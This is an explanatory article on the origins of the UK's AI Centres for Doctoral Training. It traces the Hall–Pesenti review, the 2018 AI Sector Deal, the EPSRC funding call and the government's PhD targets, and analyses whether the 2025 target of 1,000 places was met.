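# Origins of the UKRI AI Centres for Doctoral Training in the Hall–Pesenti review and the AI Sector Deal

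## Who funds doctorates in the UK, and who was involved in the AI centres

In February 2019 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, announced 16 university centres that would train yearly groups of PhD students in artificial intelligence (AI). The computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti had recommended more AI doctorates in their independent review of the UK's AI industry, published in October 2017. The Treasury funded extra PhD places in the Budget that November, and on 5 February 2018 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) opened a competition among universities to host them. The AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and the AI industry, confirmed and enlarged the plan on 26 April 2018.

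### Three ways of paying for a PhD

A doctoral student in the sciences typically lives on a studentship, an award that covers tuition fees, a living stipend and the costs of the student's own research project. EPSRC pays for studentships but leaves universities to recruit the students. In 2018 it had three routes for getting the money to them, which differed above all in who decided what the student would work on. EPSRC's *CDT 2018 Call* (2018), a set of slides for prospective bidders, compares them:

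| Route | Share of EPSRC's doctoral portfolio | Who chooses the topic | How EPSRC divides the money | Length of studentship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral Training Partnership | about 45% | The university | Formula tied to the university's grant income, every two years | 3 to 4 years |
| Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) | about 45% | EPSRC names priority areas and universities propose centres | Competition, whenever EPSRC issues a call | 4 years |
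| Industrial CASE | about 10% | A company, one PhD at a time | Formula tied to the company's recorded investment in EPSRC grants, every year | 4 years |

A Doctoral Training Partnership is a block grant to a single university. Universities that win more research funding get larger grants, and they can spend them on any subject EPSRC is responsible for. Under Industrial CASE, the company picks both the project and the university. A CDT admits students in cohorts, who start in the same year and share their training. Its grant normally runs for nine years, enough for five yearly cohorts of four-year students with a year to spare.

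A government that wanted more PhDs in one named subject had almost no choice among these routes. Universities could have spent extra block-grant money on chemistry or civil engineering, and companies choose the topics for Industrial CASE. Only the centres allowed the funder to name the subject in advance, although the general 2018 call also had an open stream in which universities proposed their own areas. According to EPSRC, UKRI "requested that EPSRC deliver this investment through the CDT call". Convenience was probably also a reason, since EPSRC had launched a general call for centres on 17 January, less than three weeks before the AI money arrived. But a centre has to win its grant before it can recruit anyone, so the first students would not start until the 2019/20 academic year, two years after the review.

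### The review and its authors

The review began as part of the Industrial Strategy, a plan by Theresa May's government to raise productivity across the country. The government identified AI as a sector with high potential in a consultation paper in January 2017, and published the full strategy in November. The strategy had five "foundations" (ideas, people, infrastructure, business environment and places) and four "Grand Challenges", fields in which the government wanted the UK to lead the world. One of the four was AI and data.

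The government announced the review on 26 February 2017, in a press release headed *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*, a few days before it published the Digital Strategy, of which the review was formally a part. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), under Greg Clark, and the culture department, soon to be the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Karen Bradley, asked Hall and Pesenti how government and industry could work together to back AI. According to the announcement, the answer "could inform a sector deal". So ministers had a deal in mind fourteen months before they published one, and commissioned the review partly to prepare for it.

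Hall was Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton. She was a former president of the British Computer Society and the first person from outside North America to lead the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists. Pesenti had co-founded Vivisimo, a text-mining and search company that IBM bought, and had led development of the Watson platform at IBM. By 2017 he was running BenevolentTech, the technology arm of the British company BenevolentAI.

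On 15 October 2017, the day the review was published, the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) described it as both "industry-led" and "independent". It was independent in the sense that neither Hall nor Pesenti was a civil servant, but both came from the kinds of institution that stood to gain from more AI funding, Hall from a university and Pesenti from an AI company. Both also signed the foreword to the *AI Sector Deal*, the government's response to their recommendations, alongside Clark and Matt Hancock. By then Hancock was culture secretary and Pesenti was Facebook's vice president of AI. Their involvement is a reason to treat the deal as a continuation of the review rather than a separate assessment of it.

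The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) groups the review's 18 recommendations under four themes. Three concern access to data, for example through "data trusts", standard agreements under which organisations could share data safely. Six concern skills. Three concern research, including a proposal to turn the Alan Turing Institute, then a data science institute with five founding universities, into a national institute for AI. The last six concern the use of AI by businesses and public services.

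In one of their 18 recommendations, Hall and Pesenti asked "government and universities" for at least 200 additional PhD places in AI at leading universities. They didn't specify a funding route or a research council to run the scheme. EPSRC appears in a different recommendation, about coordinating demand for computing power. The funders later decided to turn the PhD recommendation into a set of centres.

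### What a sector deal was

A sector deal was an agreement between the government and one industry, in which each side promised actions to raise that industry's productivity. Slides from the LEP Network (2018), which represents local business partnerships in England, describe an open call for proposals from businesses, with a few early deals to test the model. An industry had to show clear leadership before ministers would negotiate with it. The first deals covered life sciences, construction, AI and the automotive industry, and by June 2019 the UK government's *Introduction to sector deals* listed ten.

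The AI Sector Deal is a policy paper that lists the government's commitments and industry's separately under each foundation of the Industrial Strategy. In the section on people, for example, the government promised PhD funding and industry promised to contribute to the cost of the same studentships. Much of the deal covers subjects other than doctorates, such as visas, broadband, venture capital and a fund for technology in public services.

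The UK government published the detailed commitments of the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018, the day Margot James, the digital minister, presented the deal to the House of Commons. It wrote that the AI studentships would go out through "the current EPSRC call", which places the call for AI centres before these commitments. One could argue that the deal itself came before the call, because the government had written in *Introduction to Sector Deals* on 27 November 2017 that it and the AI sector "have agreed a Sector Deal". But the November text contains only a few short paragraphs on AI, about the UK's strengths and ambitions, and doesn't mention PhDs.

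### UKRI and EPSRC

The two departments set the policy and the Treasury supplied the money. According to a ministerial answer from early 2018, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the additional AI PhD places originated in the Autumn Budget, the Treasury's annual statement of tax and spending. The research councils, rather than ministers, usually run competitions between universities, and in early 2018 the councils were being reorganised.

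The call went out in UKRI's name on 5 February 2018, more than seven weeks before UKRI legally existed. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* sets UKRI up as a body corporate, an organisation with its own legal identity, but Parliament left ministers to decide when that part of the Act would take effect. Sam Gyimah, then an education minister, signed *The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 (Commencement No. 3) Regulations 2018* on 26 February, three weeks after the call, and these set the date as 30 March 2018. Universities had to submit their outline bids for AI centres by 28 March, two days before UKRI came into being.

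EPSRC was already a working research council with its own legal identity. UKRI was still being set up when EPSRC's slides of 7 March described a request from it, so of the two only EPSRC could run a competition. UKRI's name on the call shows that the programme was going to be UKRI's, but EPSRC did the work of turning the money into a competition with rules.

Under *The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2018*, most of the old research councils, including EPSRC, ceased to exist as separate bodies on 31 October 2018. EPSRC continued under the same name as a council within UKRI. Its timetable scheduled interviews for the new centres in the week of 5 November, so a university that bid in March and was interviewed in November dealt with two different legal bodies called EPSRC.

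### The Office for AI

The Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of BEIS and DCMS, was responsible for carrying out the AI Sector Deal. It was not among the Hall–Pesenti review's 18 recommendations. The government wrote in the Sector Deal that the Office "will be established", with a target of the second quarter of 2018. On that schedule, it would have been created after the deadline for outline bids in the call for AI centres.

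Other records suggest that the Office began somewhat earlier. At the end of January 2018 the two departments were advertising for a deputy director to head it, as UKAuthority's *Departments search for deputy director to coordinate work and design Grand Challenge* reported. The two-year post paid £65,000 to £80,000, and its first duty was to set up the team. On 22 March Margot James (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, described the Office in the present tense as "a joint BEIS-DCMS policy team". In May the government named Sana Khareghani, a civil servant and computer scientist, as head of the Office, according to Research Professional News' *Computer scientist to lead government's AI office* (2018). Most likely, a small team was at work by March and the Sector Deal was referring to the formal launch.

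On any of these dates, the Office came too late to have originated the AI centres. The Treasury had announced the PhD places two months before the departments advertised for someone to run the Office, and the call opened about a week after the advertisement. In its account of the call, EPSRC attributes the request to UKRI alone and does not mention the Office. The Office could have commented on the competition from March onwards, while panels were still assessing bids, and could have helped with the passage on studentships in the Sector Deal. Some of its staff may also have worked on AI skills before the Office existed, but they would have done so for the departments, in the BEIS and DCMS directorates that the new post was meant to bring together.

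The Office's main role came afterwards, when Khareghani's team had to draw up an implementation plan for each section of the deal, including PhDs, and decide how to measure progress. In June 2018 the Office and the two departments issued the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry on AI. Later that year the Office took on a review of where AI could be most useful in government, and in September 2021 it co-published the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021).

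The Office kept its own name for about six years. In 2023 the government created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over AI policy. In February 2024 its secretary of state, Michelle Donelan (2024), told Parliament that the department would drop the "Office for AI" branding. The staff joined the department's AI Policy Directorate. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* has since reported the move of AI policy to the Cabinet Office.

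### The AI Council

Hall and Pesenti's review recommended an AI Council to "help coordinate and grow AI in the UK", and the government planned for it to hold its first meeting in the second quarter of 2018. But on 13 December 2018 James told Parliament that "we are establishing an AI Council", and the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) gives 2019 as the year it began. EPSRC had planned to interview the bidders in November 2018 and make its awards in December, so the Council could not have had a say in which universities won.

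The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the AI Council, an expert committee with no statutory powers. Its members came from universities and from companies such as DeepMind and BT. Increasing AI skills was one of its three main areas of work, and Hall sat on the council as the government's "Skills Champion" for AI. The Office for AI served as its secretariat.

The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. Its members' fixed terms were ending, and the government chose to consult a wider pool of advisers instead of appointing a new council. A minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that this would make the advice more diverse. But Hall, who had proposed the Council and served on it, complained in April 2026 that without it "there is no independent advice, as far as I can see, going in." She was giving evidence to the Business and Trade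 Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

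## The review's argument for more AI doctorates

Hall and Pesenti meant the 200 additional PhD places as a starting point. In the same recommendation, the seventh in the UK government's list, they asked for the number to grow every year as the UK trained and attracted more academics to teach the students.

They gave their reasons in the review's section on skills. These amount to a skills-pipeline argument: too few trained people are holding back the AI industry, and funding more training places will relieve the shortage. Applied to PhDs, the argument needs five things to be true:

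1. Employers want more people with AI skills than the UK produces.
2. Doctorates are the bottleneck, because people with PhDs do the research and also teach everyone else.
3. Universities turn away good candidates because they can't fund them.
4. Universities can find supervisors for the extra students.
5. Enough of the graduates stay in the UK.

Funding for more AI doctorates goes unspent or pays for worse PhDs if there are too few good candidates or supervisors. If the graduates move abroad, the UK has paid to train researchers for other countries.

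### Demand for people with AI skills

Hall and Pesenti used data on job adverts as evidence of demand, and projected student enrolments at yearly growth rates of 15%, 36% and 62%. They called this method crude. The projections vary too widely to give much guidance on how many PhDs to fund. After five years, the number of students would double at the lowest rate, but would be almost five times as high at the middle rate and eleven times as high at the highest.

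Job adverts are also a rough guide to the need for doctorates. Employers can advertise the same job several times, or add "AI" to the title of a job they would have offered anyway. And a count of adverts doesn't show how many jobs need a PhD rather than a master's degree or some experience with the software.

*AI in the UK*, the April 2018 report of an inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, provides better evidence. Almost all the companies and organisations developing AI that gave evidence complained that people with advanced knowledge of machine learning were hard to find and expensive to hire. Balderton Capital, a venture capital firm, told the committee that this scarcity made AI companies more expensive to start than other technology companies.

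Employers in most industries would like skilled staff to be cheaper, so complaints of this kind deserve some scepticism. But the committee also heard that several small companies had started paying for PhD students in machine learning themselves, which is more convincing because they were spending their own money. It also raises the question of why the taxpayer should pay for something companies are willing to buy. Economists usually answer that a company can't stop a graduate from joining a competitor, so each company will fund fewer PhDs than the industry as a whole could use.

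### Why doctorates in particular

A shortage of AI skills may call for training other than PhDs. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, asked the Lords committee for more PhD training in machine learning, but the committee also heard that free tools such as Google's TensorFlow were steadily lowering the skill needed to use AI. The Royal Academy of Engineering saw a need for people who understand what AI can do for a business but couldn't advance the field themselves. Research Councils UK, which represented the research councils before UKRI, pointed to a need for economists and linguists.

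Hall and Pesenti accepted some of this. They also recommended that industry sponsor an initial 300 master's students, and that universities look into one-year conversion degrees for graduates in other subjects. These courses would have supplied a company that needed staff in 2018 much sooner than a four-year PhD.

The point about tools has since become stronger. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Business and Trade Committee in April 2026 that anyone in the room could now create software by talking to a machine. Hall, giving evidence alongside him, agreed that it was easy but said people still had to check the results at every step.

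The stronger argument for more doctorates is that universities need people to teach the master's students, and university lecturers in science nearly always have PhDs. This would be true even if companies had exaggerated their own need for PhDs. Hall made this argument to the MPs nine years after the review began. "AI professors do not grow on trees," she told them, adding that it takes a long time to produce one and that the UK needs them to train the next generation of engineers and researchers.

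However, it is hard to reconcile with the claim about demand. A new PhD who joins a company is not teaching at a university, and the worse the shortage, the more companies will pay. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, warned the Lords committee that universities were competing with the high salaries, data, computing power and talented colleagues that companies could offer. It suggested that universities consider letting a department pay more than the usual salary. If departures are the main problem, higher pay would probably help teaching more than training extra students who then leave for the same reasons.

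### Good candidates without funding

Hall and Pesenti's most concrete evidence that universities were turning people away came from Cambridge. One programme there received about 107 applications and another about 94, for about 15 places, or at least six applications per place.

Cambridge is not a typical university, though. People who want a PhD in machine learning usually apply to several places, so the same applicant may appear in both Cambridge totals and again in Edinburgh's. Some of those Cambridge rejected will have found funding elsewhere, and others won't have been good enough for a PhD anywhere.

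National figures avoid some of these problems. EPSRC classifies its students by research area, and one student can fall under several. In 2015 it had 436 students classified under AI, but only 80 were classified wholly under it. The other 356 were working partly on something else, such as applying AI in another field. Adding 200 places would therefore have more than tripled the number of students working wholly on AI, or increased the total of 436 by a little under half.

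EPSRC also estimated that demand for AI PhDs was over 500 and that about 40% of applications were good enough to accept. If the same rate held at Cambridge, the two programmes would have had about 43 and 38 acceptable applications. So some good candidates probably went without funding, but far fewer than the raw totals suggest.

### Where the figure of 200 came from

EPSRC's estimate may also explain the size of the recommendation:

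500 × 40% = 200

This is an inference from the match between the two numbers. It is plausible because critics could easily have attacked a recommendation for more places than there were acceptable candidates.

When Pesenti gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 13 December 2017, he was asked which recommendations officials had wanted toned down, and he named the number of PhDs. He said the civil servants' advice on how ambitious to be "literally changed every other day", depending on which of the two departments or No. 10 they had been talking to. There was a lot of back-and-forth, he said, about whether to put "the big number first" or start with 300, and he and Hall had also struggled over whether to include a figure of 2,000. His answers are in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

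Pesenti didn't mention EPSRC's estimate, but he admitted that he couldn't remember the final number. The 300 may have been a slip, because that was the review's figure for master's students. Judging by his account, officials and reviewers probably bargained over the figure rather than simply multiplying two numbers, and 200 was one they could defend with EPSRC's estimate.

It is less clear that this estimate supports 200 *additional* places. It does if the 500 were all people who would otherwise have gone without funding, since 200 of them were acceptable. But if the 500 included everyone who wanted an AI PhD, some of the acceptable 200 already had funding, so there was room for fewer new places.

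How much smaller depends on what counts as an AI PhD. Suppose the 436 students were everyone in training in 2015, each had a four-year award, and the 500 was a yearly figure. Then about 109 students were starting each year, leaving 91 acceptable candidates without funding. If only the 80 specialists count, about 20 were starting each year, leaving 180. Both remainders would be lower after subtracting students funded by companies, charities or their own universities, and somewhat higher because EPSRC's estimate was "over" 500. On these assumptions, 200 was a bit more than the existing pool of candidates could supply, and possibly double.

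Extra funding can also pay for students who would have done a PhD anyway. In a June 2025 Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Patrick Vallance, the science minister, acknowledged that PhD funding through UKRI had fallen between 2018 and 2022, but said the total number of PhD students had not, because funding sources had become more varied. He was talking about PhDs in general, and AI may be different. Still, if other funders can make up for a fall in public money, they can also withdraw when public money rises, so 200 more awards may not have meant 200 more PhDs.

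### Supervisors and overseas candidates

Hall and Pesenti recognised that universities couldn't simply add places without more candidates and supervisors, but they also claimed that universities could support three times more students. Both claims can be true if existing supervisors had time to spare and the tighter limit was the number of good candidates whom the funders were allowed to pay for.

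The claim about capacity is hard to check against the 200 places because it again depends on whom one counts. Tripling the 80 specialists would have made room for 160 more students, 40 fewer than the review asked for, while tripling all 436 would have made room for almost 900. Universities hoping to receive the students and their funding also had little reason to give a low estimate of how many they could supervise.

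Pesenti was more cautious in front of the Lords committee. He thought the UK needed thousands of AI PhDs within a decade, but told the peers it couldn't get there immediately, because universities would first need the "faculty and fellows" to train them. To address this, the review recommended creating the Turing AI Fellowships, with a dedicated fund to recruit leading researchers from around the world. By June 2018 the government was planning an initial cohort of 10 fellows, who could supervise only a small fraction of 200 new students a year.

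Hall and Pesenti called for PhD funding to be opened to overseas candidates, which was the obvious solution if candidates were scarcer than supervisors. This would have made a target of 200 much easier to reach without lowering standards. It would also have cost more per student, since universities charge overseas students higher fees. And a student who has already moved country for a PhD may be more willing to leave the UK for a job.

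The government was still working on recruitment from abroad years later. In an answer to Parliament, a minister described a new AI scholarship that would bring "the brightest to the UK's universities". Vallance told the Lords in 2025 that the scholarship and a separate AI fellowship were in development.

Another way to find more candidates was to attract people in the UK who weren't applying. The consultancy PwC told the Lords committee that 27% of the female students it had surveyed would consider a career in technology, compared with 61% of the male students. Hall and Pesenti recommended public information to break down stereotypes about who works in AI. That could increase the number of candidates over time, but it was unlikely to produce many more PhD applicants by 2019.

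### Whether the graduates stay

The most direct test would be to follow people with AI doctorates and see where they work several years later. It is still early to do this for students at the new centres. The first cohort started in the 2019/20 academic year, and Viscount Camrose, then a minister, told Parliament in December 2023 that the last had started. Each student has four years of funding, so the first would have finished in about 2023 and the last would finish in about 2027.

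Broader evidence on migration is mixed. Lawrence told MPs in April 2026 that roughly as many skilled people come to the UK as leave it, unlike in Italy, which educates many people who then go abroad. If that holds for AI, the UK is not running out of talent. But a large share of British-trained PhDs could still be leaving and being replaced by people trained elsewhere. The UK's AI industry would then be fine, but the argument for funding the PhDs would be weaker, because the industry would depend more on the UK being an attractive place to work.

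At the same hearing, the MP Joshua Reynolds cited a 2025 government study in which one in three UK AI leaders were actively considering moving their bases overseas, mostly to the US. "We are two who are not," Hall replied. Lawrence warned that a lot depends on who counts as an AI leader. The question was about moving a base, so it was probably aimed at heads of companies rather than recent graduates. Many people who consider moving also never do. But if many AI companies did leave, new PhDs would have fewer reasons to stay.

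Hall's two examples of British success are mixed. She told the MPs that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for physics, had "started in Edinburgh". He went on to make his career in North America. Her other example was Demis Hassabis, who sold DeepMind to Google but stayed in the UK. An American company owns the results of DeepMind's research, but the UK still has the jobs and a large employer for its graduates. Whether DeepMind counts as a success depends on whether the aim was a British-owned industry or skilled work in Britain.

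When asked what would happen if the government did nothing, Hall said the UK would "slip off the radar" because it was living on a legacy that it needed to maintain. Her prediction fits her case for training more professors, but it rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

### What the Lords committee wanted

Some of the peers thought 200 places were far too few. Lord Puttnam told Pesenti in December 2017 that people outside the UK had been impressed by the review until they reached the number of PhDs, and then doubted that the country was serious. He asked whether Pesenti would like to "add a nought", because he wanted a number large enough to make vice-chancellors rethink where they put their resources.

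Pesenti sympathised, but said that one way to kill a project in business is to make it more ambitious. He preferred to start with something achievable and keep adding to it. When Puttnam asked which one recommendation he most wanted from the committee, Pesenti chose talent, with a goal of 10,000 within ten years. That averages 1,000 a year, five times the number in the review.

The Lords committee reported that Pesenti had spoken of "tens of thousands" of PhD places within the next decade, which overstates what he told them. In the transcript, his ten-year goal is 10,000. He spoke of tens of thousands as the "end game", but he explained this as a whole new workforce that would write programs and approach problems differently, and not all of those people would need PhDs.

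The committee published its report on 16 April 2018, after the call for AI centres had opened and ten days before the Sector Deal. It welcomed the extra PhD places but thought the UK needed to do more. Its main proposal was to expand them further through a scheme in which the public and private sectors would each pay half. It also wanted the Alan Turing Institute and the Office for AI to find ways to attract more women and ethnic minority students to the publicly funded PhDs. It wanted the Turing Institute to develop conversion courses of three to six months as well.

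An equal split of the cost would have been a good test of the claim that companies were desperate for PhDs, because the number of places would have depended on how many they would help pay for. It would also have favoured the topics and universities that companies already liked. The committee suggested Doctoral Training Partnerships as one model and described them as a scheme in which a research council and a private sponsor share the cost, a description that fits Industrial CASE better.

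By the time the government replied, it had moved partway towards the committee's position. In the Sector Deal, it set a target of at least 1,000 government-backed places at any one time by 2025, alongside industry's contribution to the studentships. Ministers announced the target in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018).

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) answers the committee's seven recommendations on skills together. Ministers wrote about apprenticeships, the planned master's programme, visas, and a group on skills within the future AI Council. They neither accepted nor rejected the matching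 scheme, and they offered no specific plan for recruiting a wider range of PhD students, although elsewhere they promised to work on diversity in the AI workforce.

On doctorates, the joint answer mainly offered new loans for doctoral study from the 2018/19 academic year. A loan can help someone whom a university has accepted but can't fund. Unlike a studentship, though, the student has to repay it. Borrowing to do a PhD is not very attractive to someone with a good offer from a technology company.

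The committee also worried about the supply of people from abroad. The government had doubled the number of visas for "exceptional talent" from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, across all fields. The committee thought this was still too few, and the standard too high for many of the developers companies needed. It suggested adding machine learning to the list of shortage occupations, which would have helped companies hire people below that standard. In their reply, ministers repeated the new figure of 2,000 and promised to promote the existing visa routes to AI specialists, but did not take up the shortage-list suggestion.

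The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, two weeks after the planned interviews for the new centres. Lord Hollick, a committee member, called the extra PhD places and visas "a good start" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). He also asked the government to replace the EU research funding that the UK stood to lose through Brexit, arguing that the UK received a disproportionately large share because its AI sector was so strong.

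## What the government promised, and what the numbers count

Official figures for AI doctorates mix up starts (students who begin a PhD in a given year) and places at any one time (everyone in training on a given date), and a few figures could be for completed doctorates. These counts differ greatly when a PhD takes four years. If 200 students start every year and nobody drops out, 800 are in training from the fourth year onwards, and nobody graduates until the end of that year.

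### From the review to the White Paper

In the version the UK government published, Hall and Pesenti recommended at least 200 additional places, with the number growing "year on year". The recommendation doesn't include the words "a year", but the growth makes most sense if 200 is the number of places starting each year.

The review's aim of exceeding 1,000 new AI doctorates by 2025 is harder to interpret. If it refers to PhD starts, universities could have reached 1,000 with five intakes of 200, from 2018 to 2022. If it refers to completed PhDs, it was much more demanding. Anyone finishing a four-year PhD by autumn 2025 had to start by autumn 2021, and four intakes of 200 from 2018 to 2021 would have produced only 800 graduates, so the intake would have had to grow quickly.

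The Treasury responded within six weeks. The UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017), published on 22 November, set aside over £75 million for the review's main recommendations and promised to "initially fund 450 PhD researchers". The £75 million had to cover early work on data trusts as well as PhDs. The 450 researchers are presumably students starting a PhD, but the Treasury gave no dates for them. "Initially" suggests that it already expected to fund more.

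Five days later, the UK government's *Industrial Strategy White Paper* promised £45 million for additional PhDs and at least 200 extra places a year by 2020–21, with further growth into the next decade. The pledge was about PhD starts. Hall and Pesenti had wanted places "dedicated to AI", but the government promised PhDs in "AI and related disciplines", and this wider range of subjects makes any target easier to meet.

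The Budget and White Paper figures fit together neatly:

£45 million ÷ 450 students = £100,000 per student

The match suggests that the £45 million was the PhD share of the Budget's £75 million, rather than new money. It would not have paid for the White Paper's pledge for long. At £100,000 per student, each intake of 200 costs £20 million over a four-year PhD, so £45 million would have covered two intakes and a quarter of a third.

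The White Paper lists the £45 million as part of the AI Sector Deal, although the government's short web page on sector deals from the same day does not. So the deal existed in outline, with money for PhDs, ten weeks before EPSRC opened the AI call.

### What the Sector Deal added to the call

By 5 February 2018, when the call opened, the government had already announced both a sum of money and a yearly number of students. The call turned these into centres that would recruit yearly cohorts. The plan was for 150 students to start in 2019/20 and 200 in each of the next four years:

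150 + (4 × 200) = 950 starts

A small batch of AI studentships had a start date of October 2018, a year before the new centres took their first students. This batch may help to explain the Treasury's figure of 450, because the centres' first two cohorts add up to 350, and another 100 students in October 2018 would have brought the total to 450 by 2020/21. That is a guess, and 100 may be too many for a small batch.

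In the Sector Deal of 26 April, the UK government repeated the White Paper's pledge of 200 extra studentships a year by 2020–21. It went beyond the White Paper in three ways:

- it set a target of at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025;
- it put the government's investment in the centres at £100 million;
- it added an estimated £60 million from industry.

The increase from £45 million to £100 million may not have been a major change of policy. At £100,000 per student, 950 starts cost £95 million. If EPSRC was already planning for five cohorts of about this size in February, it must have been counting on something close to £100 million. In that case the deal announced a sum that was already planned. The £45 million may have covered only the first few years of spending.

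The 2025 target was a clearer change. The government had already promised a number of new students each year, and it now also promised a total number in training by 2025, which would depend on how long PhDs lasted and whether the intake kept growing. The target came too late to affect the universities' outline bids, which had been due four weeks earlier.

The government also left the old figure of 450 in the deal. A few pages after pledging 200 a year and 1,000 at any one time, it wrote that it "will be funding 450 new PhD places", and described this and other measures as "just the first steps". The three figures are compatible if the 450 were a first instalment, but a reader who saw only that passage would think the programme was half its actual size. The passage is in the original PDF of the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* and was still in the web version updated in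 May 2019, three months after the announcement of the 16 centres.

Ministers added to the confusion. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018), the government told the House of Commons that it would create "200 additional PhDs in AI and related disciplines by 2021". A nearly identical text published by the UK government gives the number as 200 "per annum". Without "per annum", the promise reads as a total of 200 rather than a yearly intake. The spoken version could even mean 200 graduates by 2021, which was impossible because the centres' first students would not finish until about 2023.

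### Industry's share

The £60 million from industry was an estimate, because companies had not yet agreed to support particular centres, and it turned out to be low. In October 2019 the government put industry's contribution at £78 million and also counted £23 million from universities, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019). With the government's £100 million, the total was £201 million, or about £200,000 per student for 1,000 students.

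This is some evidence for the review's claim that companies wanted more AI PhDs, though it would be stronger if all of the £78 million was cash. Companies often support doctoral centres with staff time, data or equipment, which are hard to value.

Companies were slower to commit to the master's courses, which industry was supposed to fund. Universities planned up to 200 places for September 2019. By February, eleven companies had agreed to pay for up to 50 of them, according to FE News, an education news site. More may have joined before the courses began, but the early figures suggest that companies were more willing to add to public money than to pay for training alone.

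### Four different figures of 1,000

Four separate announcements about PhDs between 2017 and 2019 included the number 1,000. The first came in the Spring Budget of March 2017, seven months before Hall and Pesenti published their review. The Treasury promised £90 million for 1,000 extra PhD places "in areas aligned with the industrial strategy". Times Higher Education's *Budget 2017* (2017) describes this as part of a £250 million investment in research talent. Some of the students may have worked on AI, but the money was for a much wider range of subjects and was unrelated to the AI centres.

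The government made its latest promise when it announced the centres in February 2019, with 1,000 students at 16 centres. In October it spoke of 1,000 new places "over the next five years". The 1,000 is the total number of students starting across the five cohorts.

| Date | Announcement | What the 1,000 counts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Spring Budget | Extra students funded in total | Any area in the industrial strategy |
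| October 2017 | Hall–Pesenti review | New doctorates by 2025, either starts or completions | AI |
| April 2018 | AI Sector Deal | Places at any one time by 2025 | AI and related disciplines |
| February and October 2019 | AI centres | Starts over five years | AI |

The size of the centres confirms that the 2019 figure was a total. Each would host more than 60 students, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres*, and 16 × 60 = 960, almost exactly the planned number of starts. That is about 12 new students a year per centre, with about 48 in training at once. The same article confuses the review with the Sector Deal. It attributes the phrase "an additional 200 doctoral studentships in AI and related disciplines a year" to a review published in April 2018, but the phrase comes from the Sector Deal, and the review had come out six months earlier.

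The remaining gap between 950 and 1,000 may be rounding, or the centres may have recruited more students than planned. In October 2019, Times Higher Education referred to the centres' "first 200 students", 50 more than the plan for that year. Five yearly intakes of 200 would total 1,000.

The number of students in training at any one time would still peak at 800, not 1,000. The first cohort finishes as the fifth arrives, so only four cohorts are ever in training together.

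### Whether the government met the 2025 target

The calculation behind any such target is simple. If the intake is steady and nobody drops out:

places at any one time = starts per year × length of the PhD in years

To keep 1,000 students in training on four-year PhDs, the centres needed 250 starts a year. The Sector Deal's pledge of 200 a year was therefore not enough by itself, but the government had also promised to raise the number every year. Had it started from 200 in 2020/21 and increased the intake by about 9% a year, it would have reached the target in 2024/25:

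200 × (1.09 + 1.09² + 1.09³ + 1.09⁴) ≈ 997

The plan for the centres didn't include this growth. It kept the intake at 200 until 2023/24.

After that, the first round funded no new cohorts, and without a second round the numbers would have fallen by about 200 a year. UKRI committed £117 million to new AI centres in 2023 and later added five more. Together, the new centres have at least 230 starts a year from 2024. The table shows how many students the two rounds would have in training if every centre recruited to plan, everyone took four years and nobody left early.

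| Academic year | First round | Second round | Total in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 2020/21 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| 2021/22 | 550 | 0 | 550 |
| 2022/23 | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| 2023/24 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 2024/25 | 600 | 230 | 830 |
| 2025/26 | 400 | 460 | 860 |
| 2026/27 | 200 | 690 | 890 |
| 2027/28 | 0 | 920 | 920 |

On these numbers, the AI centres alone missed the target of 1,000 students by the end of 2025. They had about 830 students for most of that year and 860 from the autumn, so they would have needed about 16% more than planned to reach it. With 230 starts a year, they would level off at 920. The real figures could be lower, because some students drop out, or higher, because 230 is a minimum and many PhDs take longer than four years.

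However, the Sector Deal's target of 1,000 is for "government supported PhD places", and the government didn't say they all had to be at the centres. EPSRC was already funding AI students by other routes. In 2015 it had 436, including 80 specialists. If those numbers had stayed the same for ten years, adding only the specialists to the centres' students would give 940 in 2025/26, still short of the target, while adding all 436 would give 1,296.

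The broader count also makes the target much less ambitious. With 436 students already in training, the government needed only 564 more, and the centres would have provided them by 2022/23, three years early.

The literal wording favours the broader count, especially as the pledge covers "related disciplines", but the context favours the narrower one. The target appears in the same bullet point as the 200 *additional* studentships a year, and the next is about distributing them through the EPSRC call. Most readers in 2018 would probably have understood the 1,000 as the result of those extra studentships. So the government probably met the target as written, but fell somewhat short of what it appeared to promise.

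Later statements by ministers don't settle the matter. In December 2023, Viscount Camrose told Parliament that the last cohort had started, meaning that all five yearly intakes had begun. The first round was then at its peak, with about 800 students based on planned numbers, and was about to shrink.

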